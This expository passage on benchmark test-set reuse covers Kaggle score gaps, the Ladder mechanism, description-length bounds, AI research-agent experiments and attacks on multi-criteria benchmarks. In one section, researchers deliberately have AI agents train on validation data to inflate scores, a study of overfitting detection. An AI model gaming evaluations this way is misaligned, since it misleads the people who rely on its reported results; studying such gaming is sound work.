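Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions in which many people adjust their models in response to test scores over weeks or months. During a competition, participants see scores on only the public part of the test set. Scores on the private part stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. Both parts usually come from a random split of the same data, so there is no distribution gap. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was between −2 and +2 points, and it was about equally likely to go either way. Even among the top 10% of submissions, the differences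 were typically below one point, although some competitions had up to 35,000 submissions. The few large differences occurred where a test set was very small or the split was not properly random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples, the size of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. Competitions are much shorter than the life of either benchmark, but the study covers people adapting to scores, which a random search leaves out.

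### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt also designed the Ladder, a defence against their attack. The organiser of a competition chooses a step size η and keeps track of the lowest error rate released so far. If a new submission beats that rate by more than η, the organiser releases the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old one. A participant who sees the old rate again cannot tell whether the submission was slightly better than the record or much worse.

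This limits how much participants can learn about the test set. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall by η at most 1/η times. With a step of five percentage points, there can be at most 20 improvements, however many classifiers people submit. Participants learn only when each improvement happened and what the new error rate was. There are far fewer such histories than possible sequences of exact scores, so a correction for multiple comparisons can cover every classifier that any of these histories could lead to.

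The error of the released record then grows at most like

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3),

which rises very slowly with the number of submissions k. The guarantee is loose for a test set of 10,000, however. With 1,000 submissions and the best choice of step size, the published bound still allows an error of about 16 percentage points. It shows that reuse need not ruin a test set quickly, but it cannot explain why inflation on CIFAR-10 or MNIST should be below one point.

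The Ladder did much better in practice than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt simulated the random-guess attack on 4,000 labels, using a version of the Ladder without a fixed step, which releases a score if the improvement exceeds the standard error of a paired comparison. When the attacker saw exact scores, its apparent accuracy climbed far above the true 50%, while under the Ladder the bias stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of k random lists. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed.

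Nobody ran the Ladder on MNIST or CIFAR-10, where researchers have always seen exact scores. But Blum and Hardt point out that people who only check whether a new classifier scores well above the previous best are effectively using the Ladder. This probably describes some of the work on both benchmarks, but not the many published MNIST improvements that were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

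### Recipes too short to hide the test set

Arora and Zhang offer a different explanation, based on how much information it takes to describe a classifier. If k bits are enough, there are at most 2^k possible descriptions, and correcting for that many comparisons limits the inflation to roughly a constant times √(k/n). This limit holds no matter how many other classifiers the researchers tried.

A modern network contains millions of numbers, and counting them all would make this limit useless. But another researcher can start from different random numbers, follow the published recipe and get about the same accuracy, so only the recipe has to be counted. Its length depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang therefore imagine a referee who knows everything discovered before the test set existed and nothing discovered since, like Rip van Winkle after his long sleep. For the ImageNet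 test set of 2012, this referee would understand "train with momentum 0.9", but the recipe would have to include an explanation of batch normalization, a later technique for rescaling the values inside a network, because it may have become popular partly by raising scores on that test set.

They wrote such a recipe for ResNet-152, a deep network tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The recipe was 426 bits long if the referee already knew AlexNet and 729 bits long otherwise. The network's observed error rate was 4.49%, where an error means that the right label was not among its five best guesses. With 95% confidence, the true error rate was at most 7.39% using the shorter recipe and 8.49% using the longer one.

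The same calculation gives a weaker guarantee for 10,000 test images. For a network with a 5% test error rate and a 426-bit recipe, Arora and Zhang's formula gives an upper limit of about 13.5% on the true error rate. That gap of about 8.5 percentage points would be larger than VGG's drop on CIFAR-10.1. Description length can therefore explain why test-set reuse is not catastrophic, but the fresh test sets and the tuning experiments limit its effects much more tightly.

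### Tests with AI research agents

It is hard to measure how much a human researcher's success depends on earlier test scores, because the researcher can't be made to forget them. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used AI agents instead, since a fresh copy of an agent has no memory of earlier runs. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One agent, the explorer, repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set. The researchers kept a separate holdout set for their own checks.

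Each time the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent summarised its strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments). A third agent then tried to reproduce the result from this summary and the training data, without seeing the validation set or the explorer's code. It succeeded for 38 of the 41 best scores, including 7 of the 8 on CIFAR-10. A summary this short cannot hold the labels of thousands of validation images, so most of the explorer's progress must have come from strategies that work without them.

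However, success only meant coming within 5% of the explorer's score. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% accuracy, this allows a loss of 4.7 points, so the test could miss scores inflated by one or two points. The explorers' holdout scores are more direct evidence, and they closely followed the validation scores on all eight datasets.

In a second experiment, the explorers received only one bit of feedback per model: whether it had beaten the previous best. This is a stricter form of the Ladder because it withholds even the record score. These explorers did as well on the holdout data as those that saw exact scores, or slightly better. Apparently, the strategies they were choosing between differed so much in quality that exact scores were unnecessary.

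The one-bit feedback also allows a confidence interval that remains valid despite the reuse. Bertran and colleagues set a limit of 50 models and seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so by the seventh there are

C(49, 6) ≈ 14 million

possible feedback histories, where C(49, 6) is the number of ways to place the other six improvements among the remaining 49 models. After a correction for all of them, the interval for the final CIFAR-10 classifier ran from 2.5 points below its score of 93.9% to 2.0 points above it. Without any reuse, 5,000 validation images would have given an interval of about 0.7 points either way.

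To check that the summaries could expose overfitting, the researchers then tried to cause it. They gave explorers the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score. For several datasets, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. CIFAR-10, for example, had 200 validation images instead of 5,000, and 10% of its labels were wrong. The explorers began to train on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the validation score at every one of those 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

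This contrast shows that the method detects gross overfitting. It is weaker evidence that the method would detect the gradual kind that might affect a public benchmark, because training on the validation images is a much stronger form of misuse than looking at scores.

The agents also differ from Arora and Zhang's sleeping referee because they had learned about modern network designs from decades of published research, including designs that became popular through good scores on CIFAR-10. Bertran and colleagues took both their validation and their holdout images from the official CIFAR-10 test set. If the community had already adapted its designs to those images, both scores would be inflated but would still agree. The experiment therefore measures the overfitting that a new round of research adds, as does the study by Fregonara and colleagues.

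### Several scores weaken the protection

The Ladder works because a single ranking has only one record to beat. Many newer benchmarks report separate scores for several tasks, and users can weight them as they like. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that reporting scores this way can remove much of the Ladder's protection.

In their example, three models score (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria, where lower is better. The first model is best if only the first criterion matters, the second if both matter equally, and the third if only the second criterion matters. All three can set a record, and each record releases information about the test set. The number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

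Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the required test-set size grows like log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log k, the required size grows like √k, as it does when every submission receives a score. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, though the required sizes also depend on constant factors.

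They then used stored answers from existing models to attack four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They submitted random rules for deciding which of two models should answer each question, rather than random labels, and combined the rules that did well by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. One form of feedback revealed only new records in the overall score. The other revealed a submission's separate task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

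When the feedback included several scores, the final rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95.2% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. With a single overall score, this happened in 48.5% of trials, so reporting only new records is not a complete defence either. Requiring a clear margin helped much more with a single score. On one benchmark, a margin of half a percentage point left such false winners in 8.4% of trials with a single score and 66.8% with several.

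These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. MNIST and CIFAR-10 papers mostly compare a single score, accuracy, so the result is consistent with the Ladder as a partial explanation for those two benchmarks. But it makes their good record weak evidence about benchmarks where developers respond to many scores at once.
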